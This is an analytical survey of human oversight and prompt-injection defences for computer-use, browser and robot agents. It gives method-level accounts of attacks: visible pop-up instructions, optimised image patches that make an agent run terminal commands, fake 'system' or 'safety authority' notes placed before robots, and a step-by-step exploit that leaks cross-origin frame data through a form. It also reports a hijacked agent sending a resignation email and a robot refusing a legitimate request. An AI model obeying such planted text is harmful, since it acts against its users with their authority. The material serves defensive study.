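Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose using the approval log to determine an agent's level. At tier T2 of their scale, a person approves every material action after seeing which resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the log shows that the person consistently approves actions by reflex, they classify the deployment as T3, even if it is configured as T2.

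One indicator in the log is approval latency, the time between the request and the click. An employee who approves a claim with four receipts in two seconds cannot have opened them. A long delay is weaker evidence of care, because the employee may have been doing something else. The log also gives the edit rate and the rejection rate, the shares of proposals that the reviewer changes or turns down. These are hard to interpret alone, since a reviewer may reject nothing out of carelessness or because the agent made no mistakes.

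Habituation tests avoid this problem by planting a known number of mistakes. The tester periodically inserts a proposal that is materially wrong but harmless, and the software blocks it from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it. Suppose a company puts 20 claims with wrong amounts into an employee's queue and the employee catches five. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 47%. Even 20 planted errors measure one person's attention only roughly, so a company would do better to pool results across a department.

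The planted errors should also resemble errors that matter. A reviewer who spots a wrong total may still miss a changed bank account. Reviewers who know about the tests may also read more carefully for a while. At T3, where the danger is in the handover, Hsu and colleagues would measure how long the person takes to respond and regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Their paper is a working draft that describes these tests but reports no results from them.

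### From human approval to automatic checks

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment close to a habituation test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task with coding agents. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

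The totals that Anthropic gives are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. People also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, who may block more than 13.6%. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked many safe ones too would score just as well.

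In usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the requests are probably safe, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with hundreds of small ones.

The classifier is part of Anthropic's auto mode. It checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.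 The published data are specific to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. For many users, the agent was already autonomous in practice, and the new default makes this the official setting.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

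Anthropic tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by having Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic ones into records of real coding work. On a set that included attacks Anthropic never saw, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were built to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

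### The Trajectory Labs test and Willison's objection

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's Codex coding agent with its own automatic review, and 19.03% of the time without that review.

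The test included browser tasks performed through screenshots, so it is more relevant to visual agents than most of Anthropic's data. OpenAI's models had higher attack success rates on the browser tasks. Trajectory Labs used its own simple connection to the browser, so it did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of its review system by the time Anthropic published.

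Although all 720 attempts failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence (the limit is about 3/*n* for *n* independent attempts). But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. The test also provides little evidence of what the classifier contributes. With auto mode's checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result.

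Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, accepts that constant approval requests do not make people safe and that auto mode is an improvement. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He imagines a third-party software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because fetching files before a test is ordinary. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

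Independent evidence gives him some support. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested Claude models against ten difficult attacks through Anthropic's computer-use interface, with its default safety classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted all ten. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from an address resembling a colleague's, and sent the impostor a sales report. This kind of attack is hard to recognise from the action alone, because the user had asked the agent to send a colleague a report. The tests did not use auto mode, and ten attacks chosen for their difficulty cannot establish a general success rate.

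### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where the data behind an action came from, whereas a classifier judges whether the action looks dangerous. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, label each piece of data T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted, which they write as T ⊔ U = U. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

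The expense agent could use the trust labels as follows:

1. The software labels the employee's request T and the emailed receipt U.
2. It stores the receipt in a variable. The model that plans the work sees the variable's name but not the picture.
3. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to read the amount. That model has no tools, so an instruction printed on the receipt cannot make it act. Its answer goes into another variable, also labelled U.
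4. The planning model proposes an action, such as entering the amount in the form.
5. The software compares the labels with the company's policy. The policy might accept an untrusted amount but require T for the payee and for the decision to submit.
6. If the labels comply, the action goes ahead without a prompt. If they don't, the software asks the employee.

Willison proposed using two models in 2023. This improves on the taint tracing that NVIDIA recommends, which would treat every action after the first receipt as suspect. With two models, the planning model never reads the receipt, so its decisions remain trusted. If the receipt contains new bank details in small grey type, those details stay in an untrusted variable, and any attempt to use them as the payee triggers an approval prompt.

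The guarantee depends on correct labels and a sensible policy, and it applies only to what the policy covers. If a dishonest restaurant prints €480 instead of €48, the amount passes because the policy allows amounts to come from receipts. An amount the model misreads passes too. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not as a check on the model's own mistakes. Against attacks, they consider it stronger than training or classifiers, and they cite research in which attackers broke more than a dozen such defences.

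An agent cannot plan some tasks without reading untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs to do. If the planning model reads it, all its later decisions become untrusted, and the user has to approve ten actions. The user can instead endorse the email once, which relabels it as trusted and lets the agent do all ten jobs. This saves nine prompts, but the endorsement covers everything in the email, so a user who gives it carelessly also approves any hidden eleventh instruction.

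### Counting human interventions

Kolluri and colleagues define two metrics for how much human attention a secure agent needs. Both use *v*, the number of actions in a task that break the policy and would therefore go to a person:

- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of *v* over all successfully completed tasks.
- TCR@*k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

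Suppose the expense agent attempts five claims:

| Claim | Completed | Interventions (*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Yes | 0 |
| Train | Yes | 0 |
| Taxi | Yes | 1 |
| Conference fee | Yes | 3 |
| Client dinner | No | 4 |

The load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, because the failed dinner claim does not count. TCR@0 is 2/5, or 40%. TCR@1 and TCR@2 are both 60%. TCR@3 is 80%, and allowing more interventions does not raise it because the dinner claim failed anyway. The two metrics need to be read together. If the conference claim had also failed, the load would have dropped from 4 to 1, which looks like progress, but the highest completion rate would have fallen to 60%.

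Kolluri and colleagues applied these metrics to AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without intervention. FIDES, an existing agent with information-flow control, completed 50.1%, and the team's own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia can use the labels and policies to plan a route that avoids approval prompts, and it can request endorsement.

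On WASP, Prudentia blocked every attack without needing a person. Without protection, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the agent, depending on the model and site. These conditions were easy for information-flow control because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. Both metrics also assume that the person would approve each flagged action in a completed task. They measure how often an agent asks for approval, not whether anyone reads the request, though the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people who get fewer requests will read them more carefully.

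### When one screenshot mixes trusted and untrusted content

Prudentia read web pages as structured text, so software could replace each user's post with a variable. A screenshot isn't divided into separate parts like this. It can show the expense portal's "submit" button alongside a stranger's email, and if the whole image gets a single label, that label has to be U (untrusted). Every later click would then need approval.

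One solution is to have website operators label their own pages. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a browser agent that relies on these labels and asks the user only when an action would break a policy. They tested it on 28 interlinked websites that they had built and labelled themselves. The agent blocked all 56 attacks, even when they let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted content. It completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But SPIDES works from a text description of the page instead of pixels, and most websites do not have these labels today.

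Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA for agents that look at the screen. It hides application content from the planning model except in regions that fixed rules mark as trusted. A language model writes these rules once for each type of page, using the page's structure but not its text. The agent cannot click or type in a hidden region. When the agent needs a value from one, a quarantined model reads the value, and the software checks it against an independent source before the agent may act on it. For instance, if the value is the name of a software package in a forum post, the software might check it against what the planning model already knew. The name in the post does not affect which names the check accepts.

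The table shows results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. CaMeL-CUA is an earlier design that writes its whole plan before looking at the screen. An attack counts if it succeeded in any of three runs.

| Agent | Successful attacks, 65 tasks | Same tasks completed under attack | Harmless OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
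| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |

SA-CUA loses little performance on tasks under attack, but it loses nearly half of the harmless tasks, many of which require acting on information that no independent source can confirm. On 115 hand-labelled web screens, it let through no untrusted free text but also hid 56% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. It does not protect confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information publicly.

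*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Its agent also hides untrusted regions. Before each action, it commits to a short program that fixes its queries about the hidden content and where the answers may go. Over 6,000 runs on ordinary web tasks, it succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. These runs contained no attacks. The security claim rests on a proof that assumes the trusted parts of the screen are already identified, whereas SA-CUA has to identify them itself.

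Secure-CUA can let an untrusted value fill a field chosen in advance, so the amount on a photographed receipt could go straight into an expense claim, whether or not it is correct. SA-CUA would need to check the amount against another record, such as a company card statement. A taxi fare paid in cash has no second record, so SA-CUA would send that claim back to the employee.

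## Attacks through what the agent sees

An attacker can target a vision-language agent by putting readable instructions on a page, publishing an image with pixels tuned to steer the model, or placing a sign in front of a robot. These attacks require different kinds of access and knowledge, and human supervision helps more against some than others.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Would a person watching notice? |
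|---|---|---|---|
| Readable instructions on a page | Some content in a page, email or chat that the agent opens | Almost nothing about the user or the agent | Usually, if they look at the screen in time |
| Optimised image patch | An image at a fixed position on a page | The model's internals and the page layout | They would see a picture, with no instruction to read |
| Printed sign in a scene | A surface in the camera's view | Roughly what the robot does, and sometimes its name | They could read it, but might take it for an ordinary notice |

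### Readable instructions on a page

Attackers can hide text in a page's code, where people don't see it. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench* that this does not work against agents that rely on screenshots. To influence such an agent, the attacker has to display the text on the screen, where a person could read it too.

Cao and colleagues rebuilt five platforms for this benchmark, released in June 2025. In 306 test cases, they planted visible instructions in pop-up adverts on their versions of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in ordinary messages in an email client and Messenger. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the user's request or the agent's design and doesn't need to break into a platform, because anyone can send an email or run a shop page.

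In about 72% of the cases, the malicious task extended beyond the browser. One task was to find a file of bank details on the computer and copy the contents into a web form. Three language models voted on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The highest success rates on any platform were 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents. These maximums do not describe a typical agent or site.

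Agents were more likely to follow an instruction that resembled the task they were already doing. This puts the expense agent at risk, because a false notice about bank details fits naturally into an expense claim. The instruction's position in the task, early or late, made little difference, and warnings in the system prompt were largely ineffective.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Later tests of newer models gave different results, and in some of them current browser agents resisted hand-written attacks. Those tests used different attacks and tasks from VPI-Bench, so the difference in results does not measure progress.

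Cao and colleagues assumed that nobody was watching the agent, since people can usually spot such attacks easily. An employee who shares the browser with the expense agent at level 2 has a fair chance of noticing a strange pop-up. At level 5, the employee would see only the log, probably after the damage was done.

### Image patches that steer the model

An optimised patch contains no readable instruction. Someone with a copy of a VLM can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, then repeat the calculation until the picture makes a chosen output likely. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AgentHijack* to make agents run harmful commands in a terminal, the window where a user types commands to the operating system. In simplified form, they looked for the patch δ that solves:

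minimise the average of *L*(*m*(*i* ⊕ δ), *s*), with a change of at most ε to any pixel

Here *i* is a screenshot, *i* ⊕ δ is the same screenshot with the patch added, *m* is the model, and *s* is the command the attacker wants. The loss *L* is large when the model is unlikely to produce *s*. The limit ε was about 32 of the 255 brightness levels, so the patch still resembled the original picture. A person might notice some graininess but would have no reason to connect it with a command.

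The team put the patches on two kinds of web page that it controlled and gave the agents four harmless tasks, such as recording a page summary. The attacks had 15 goals, including copying a private key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. Testing every combination of goal, page type and task on five models gave 600 online cases.

Liu and colleagues measured success at three points:

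- T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the attacker's full command.
- TAPR is the share in which the parser, the software that turns the model's text into actions, recognises the intended action.
- E2E-ASR is the share in which the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with the private key copied.

| Model | T-ASR | TAPR | E2E-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
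| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The first drop, from 84.5% to 47.0%, occurs between the model's text and the parser. Some models surrounded the command with explanations, broke it into fragments or produced a single click instead. A live page also differs slightly from the screenshots used in training, because the browser may crop, compress or shift the image. Liu and colleagues sometimes describe T-ASR as an offline measurement, so part of the drop may come from the move to live pages.

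The second loss, from 47.0% to 20.3%, occurs when the agent tries to carry out the action. It may type into the wrong window, perform steps in the wrong order or lack the necessary privileges. UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but often misclicked or repeated itself, and it never caused the intended damage. Such errors are poor protection against attacks, because a developer who fixes the agent's clicking would also remove that protection.

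The overall 20.3% also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes. All the harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the attacks easier. An office agent without a terminal could not run these commands, and the experiment does not show whether a patch could guide it through several clicks in an expense portal.

The patches were sensitive to position. In one control experiment, a patch produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training, but in none of the 96 trials at eight nearby positions. Someone who emails a patched receipt to the expense agent can't easily control where the image will appear on the employee's screen.

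The attacker also needs access to the model that the agent uses. Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the model they attacked, and all five models were small ones that anyone can download. Chang and colleagues tested whether an attack built on one model works on others. They optimised faint noise across whole images against Qwen2.5-VL and succeeded in up to 94% of misleading cases on that model. The same images succeeded at most 14% of the time on InternVL3, another open model, and about 1% on GPT-4o. Compressing the images as JPEGs cut the best result on Qwen from 94% to under 4%, or to 8% when the attacker had trained the noise to survive compression.

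A company that runs an open model on its own computers is therefore more exposed to this attack than one that uses a closed model, at least if the attacker can find out which model the company uses. Robots may be partly exposed even when their full model is private. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of models that control robots directly, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain that developers usually reuse a pretrained visual encoder, the part that converts images into numbers, and change it little or not at all. If that encoder is public, an attacker can study it without having the rest of the system.

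### Signs placed in a physical scene

An attack with a printed sign needs no optimisation or access to the model. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (August 2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues took overhead photographs of a robot arm's workspace containing three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. They gave a VLM the photograph and a command, such as to place a fruit in the blue basket, and it returned a plan. The robot did not carry out the plans, so the results concern planning, not physical harm.

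The team wrote 20 misleading notes and tested each one, along with a neutral greeting as a control, in three scene layouts with three command wordings. They ran each combination ten times on each of three models, all fairly old by now, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the plan chose the item and basket that the note called for. This happened in 27.0% of attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, and never with the greeting.

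The type of note mattered more than the layout. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that proposed a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's own command stated a rule, and then in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. A more detailed command thus made these two models easier to mislead, because it gave the note a rule to replace.

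A keyword search found that the models mentioned the note in their stated reasoning in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its plan, but they suggest that making text harder to overlook would not protect the robot. A monitoring program could also use them to pause any plan that cites a sign as its reason for departing from the command.

Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to its overlooking the notes, and they write that it always complied when it mentioned one. Their figures contradict the claim that it always complied. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of about 1,710 failed attacks, or roughly 345 trials, and followed it in only 90 trials. When its explanation mentioned the note, Qwen rejected it about four fifths of the time, compared with about two fifths for Gemini and a quarter for GPT-4o. Qwen often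 didn't mention the note, but that only partly explains its resistance.

The team then tested three mitigations:

- A warning in the prompt told the model to ignore instructions in the scene.
- A second, separate call to the same model compared the plan with the original command and corrected it if necessary.
- Text-recognition software covered all text in the image before the model received it.

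| Attack success rate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack, and none of the mitigations reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task never required the robot to read anything. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may need to read warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicine labels. Covering the text would make the expense agent useless, because it has to read the receipt.

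An earlier study shows how well signs work from a moving vehicle. In January 2026, Ling, Hu and colleagues reported success rates of up to 98% across ten older models in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. Their attacker cannot query the target system, doesn't know what its user will ask, and knows only public information, such as the system's name, which the signs use to address it. The attacker generates many candidate messages, uses a different model to find those easiest to read in a scene, and places the best one where a public vision model's attention is highest.

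On a small ground vehicle with a camera, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. An attack counted as successful if a target word appeared in the output. This test is weak for a system that answers questions but more reasonable for navigation, where a single word such as "stop" can be a complete action.

The attack's success rate fell from 81–99% at one metre to 5–36% at five metres, though a vehicle driving towards a sign will often get close enough for it to work. Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to viewing angle holds only up to about 20 degrees. At 60 degrees, it succeeded 3–31% of the time.

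Ten volunteers rated the signs as generally readable in the conditions where the attack worked best. They rated only legibility, not whether a passer-by would find a notice on a paper bag suspicious. Covering all detected text was again the strongest defence. A filter that covered only certain keywords preserved more useful signs, but attackers could avoid those keywords.

### Telling a warning from a trick

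A robot that covers up all text to avoid being misled also cannot read a "wet paint" notice. Chang and colleagues examined this dilemma in their April 2026 paper on trust boundaries. They call it a fail-open error when an agent follows misleading text and a fail-closed error when it disregards a legitimate warning. Both errors are unsafe. In engineering, "fail closed" normally means stopping when in doubt, but here the agent continues into the hazard.

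In one demonstration, a user asked a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note saying that the paint was still wet. An agent using GPT-4o ignored the note and moved the toy. In another scene, a nearby artwork contained a phrase telling the reader to stop and look around. The same agent raised a false safety alert and refused a legitimate request. Making the agent more attentive to text would help with the first error but worsen the second.

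Chang and colleagues tried a filter that removed every embedded instruction in their image-editing tests. It reduced the success of misleading text to zero, but also the share of legitimate notices that the agent followed, such as a copyright warning. They therefore propose a defence that calls the model three times:

1. An observation step transcribes all text and symbols in the image that might be relevant, without deciding what to do about them.
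2. A judgement step compares the transcript with the user's instruction and some safety rules for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading.
3. An execution step plans the action. If the label is "helpful", it works from the constraint in the scene and no longer receives the user's instruction. If the label is "misleading", it follows the user and disregards the text.

The table shows how often five of the seven models they tested followed each kind of text.

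| Model | Misleading text, without and with defence | Helpful text, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

GPT-5 would look perfectly secure in a test that counted only misleading text, even though it missed nearly every legitimate notice. The judgement step is essential, because with the observation step alone, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases and Claude in 29.1%, far more often than with no defence. This is probably because the transcript turns words in a picture into ordinary text, which these models give more weight.

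The defence is much weaker against optimised noise, because there may be no readable text to transcribe. When the attacker had full access to the model, misleading attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. JPEG compression worked better against this noise, but it doesn't help against a legible sign. The three calls also take time, and a car approaching a closed road may not have enough. The team's robot, driving and drone examples are individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate for physical use.

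The execution step also has a design problem: a false safety notice that gets past the judgement step replaces the user's instruction entirely. Such notices are hard to judge. When Samarakoon and colleagues used a second call to check plans, the attacks that still succeeded on Gemini were mainly those presented as safety messages.

Designers could limit the damage by letting text in a scene stop an action but not start or change one. For the expense agent, a receipt marked "duplicate" could halt a claim, but a notice about bank details could not change the payee. An attacker could still cause delays with false warnings, but a delayed claim does less harm than a payment to a stranger. The rule works less well for robots. A car facing a roadblock needs to follow the diversion sign, and stopping on a motorway because of a false sign could cause a crash.

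A better check for robots is whether the text agrees with the rest of the scene. In the drone demonstration, a sign declared a rooftop safe for landing although people were standing on it. The undefended agent chose that roof, while the defended one detected the conflict and chose another. A note about wet paint is harder to check this way because wet paint may look exactly like dry paint, leaving the note as the only evidence.

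### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command where a program expects data. Programmers can stop this because databases can keep commands and data apart. But in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

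OpenAI has reached a similar view of its own browser agent, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and comparing it to scams and social engineering. This admission is more credible because a company selling a browser agent has little to gain from making it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

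In one internal demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user had asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI says it trained the next version directly against attacks like this one. The published accounts give no success rates before and after the training, so they do not show how much the training helped.

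The strongest evidence that training helps models resist attacks comes from the Trajectory Labs test, where attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode's checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse without its automatic review. The difference suggests that developers can make models much more resistant, most likely through training. But the test did not compare the same model before and after training against attacks, so it cannot separate the effect of that training from other differences between the models.

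Even at a success rate of 0.09% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends email automatically might make that many attempts in a day.

The NCSC recommends treating a model as a "confusable deputy" and designing the system to limit the effects of a compromised output, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. An expense agent follows this advice if it takes the payee from the staff records instead of the receipt. A robot's developer can seldom keep a warning sign from affecting the robot's actions in the same way, because the robot has to be able to respond to signs. Limits on the robot's speed, force and reach would still apply whichever sign it followed.

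## How a successful attack does more damage when supervision is sparse

If developers cannot rule out prompt injection, the loss depends largely on what happens after an attack succeeds. Suppose a doctored receipt leads the expense agent to change an employee's bank details. An employee who is watching the browser can change them back within a minute. If nobody is watching, the agent may read more hostile emails, pay the wrong account for months, save the false details for later use or pass the message on to colleagues. These consequences depend on the agent's autonomy, its permissions or both.

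### More hostile content between checks

The formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the probability of at least one hijack when an agent meets *n* pieces of hostile content, each with probability *p* of hijacking it. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the result is again about 63%. If a check stops a share *c* of hijacks before they do harm, each piece's probability of causing a harmful hijack is *p*(1 − *c*). With *c* = 80%, the probability of at least one harmful hijack falls to about 18%. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any product. The table adds two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. That experiment involved coding agents, so the rates may not carry over to office work.

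| Share of hijacks the check stops | Harmful hijacks per exposure | At least one in 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% |
| 13.6%, as for Anthropic's human testers | 0.86% | 58% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 89%, as for Anthropic's classifier | 0.11% | 10% |

Longer intervals between checks also make it more likely that a hijack has happened by the time the employee checks. The chance is 4% if the employee checks after every four hostile receipts and 63% if they check after every 100. Autonomy therefore affects how much hostile content the agent encounters between checks, while permissions affect the total, because an agent that can open the whole mailbox and browse the web will encounter more than one confined to a folder of receipts.

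The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker sends the same image 100 times, and there is a 1% chance that the agent's model is vulnerable to it, in which case it works every time. The probability of at least one hijack is then only 1%. The average is still one hijack, as it would be if each attempt had an independent 1% chance, but the whole loss comes from the rare case in which all 100 attempts succeed.

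Real attacks probably lie somewhere in between. In the *AgentHijack* tests, one image patch worked almost every time at the position used in training. An attacker who buys the same product can test images in private and send only those that work, which raises *p* well above the average for all images. Similarly, a reviewer who believes a false notice once will probably believe it again.

### Later detection

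Suppose an employee reviews the agent's work at intervals of length *T* and notices a given problem with probability *c* each time. After a hijack, the next review is *T*/2 away on average, and every review that misses the problem adds another *T*. The average delay before detection is:

*T*(1/*c* − 1/2)

If monthly reviews always find the problem, the delay is half a month, but if each review finds it only a quarter of the time, the delay is three and a half months. An attacker who diverts reimbursements worth €200 a week would take roughly €430 in the first case and €3,000 in the second. A careful monthly review also finds the problem sooner than a careless weekly one, which takes three and a half weeks at the same 25% detection rate. These figures are also illustrative, and the delay will be longer if the reviewer keeps missing the same thing.

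The delay in detecting an attack depends mainly on autonomy, because the user's role determines when somebody checks the agent's work. Permissions determine how much harm each day of delay can do. Some losses are noticed without a review. An employee whose reimbursement never arrives will complain, but when a mailbox is copied, nothing goes missing to alert anyone. Copying a mailbox may take only minutes, so only a check before the transfer could prevent the loss, and more frequent reviews afterwards would do little good.

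### Acting with the user's authority

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, but its users do not. One user names the billing file as the place to save the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites it. The compiler cannot detect that it is using its own permission to fulfil the user's request.

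The attacker who emails a doctored receipt has no account on the expense portal, but the agent is logged in as the employee. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), agents that run as browser extensions inherit the user's logged-in sessions. If the agent changes the bank details, the portal therefore records the change under the employee's name, which can mislead investigators. In *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that identity checks do not help because the agent's credentials are genuine.

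In a confused deputy attack, the agent's permissions limit what an attacker can do with its authority, and its autonomy determines whether a person has a chance to refuse. A flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, shows how autonomy can matter when permissions stay the same. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security firm Manifold Security found that any other installed extension could fake the user's click and start one of the agent's built-in tasks. The agent could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently. These ratings are a vendor's judgement and do not measure how much more damage the setting causes in practice.

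### The same-origin policy and seven agentic browsers

Browsers have long defended against one website misusing a user's access to another. The same-origin policy prevents a page from reading or changing content from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, domain and port. If a user has a bank's website and a malicious website open side by side, the malicious one cannot read the user's bank balance. The policy also applies to frames (pages embedded in other pages, such as adverts).

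A browser agent can carry information across this barrier because it reads pages much as the user does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe the following attack:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which embeds a frame from another site, such as a bank.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads the page and the frame, along with an instruction to include the frame in its summary and enter the summary in a form.
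4. The agent fills in the form, which submits itself to the attacker.

To stop this attack, approval would have to come before the agent types. Asking for approval before the agent presses "submit" would not work, because the agent never presses it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They used their own test pages and asked each agent what it could see and do. The table gives the results most relevant to the attack.

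| Browser agent | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page at the user's request | Typed when told to follow the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
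| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

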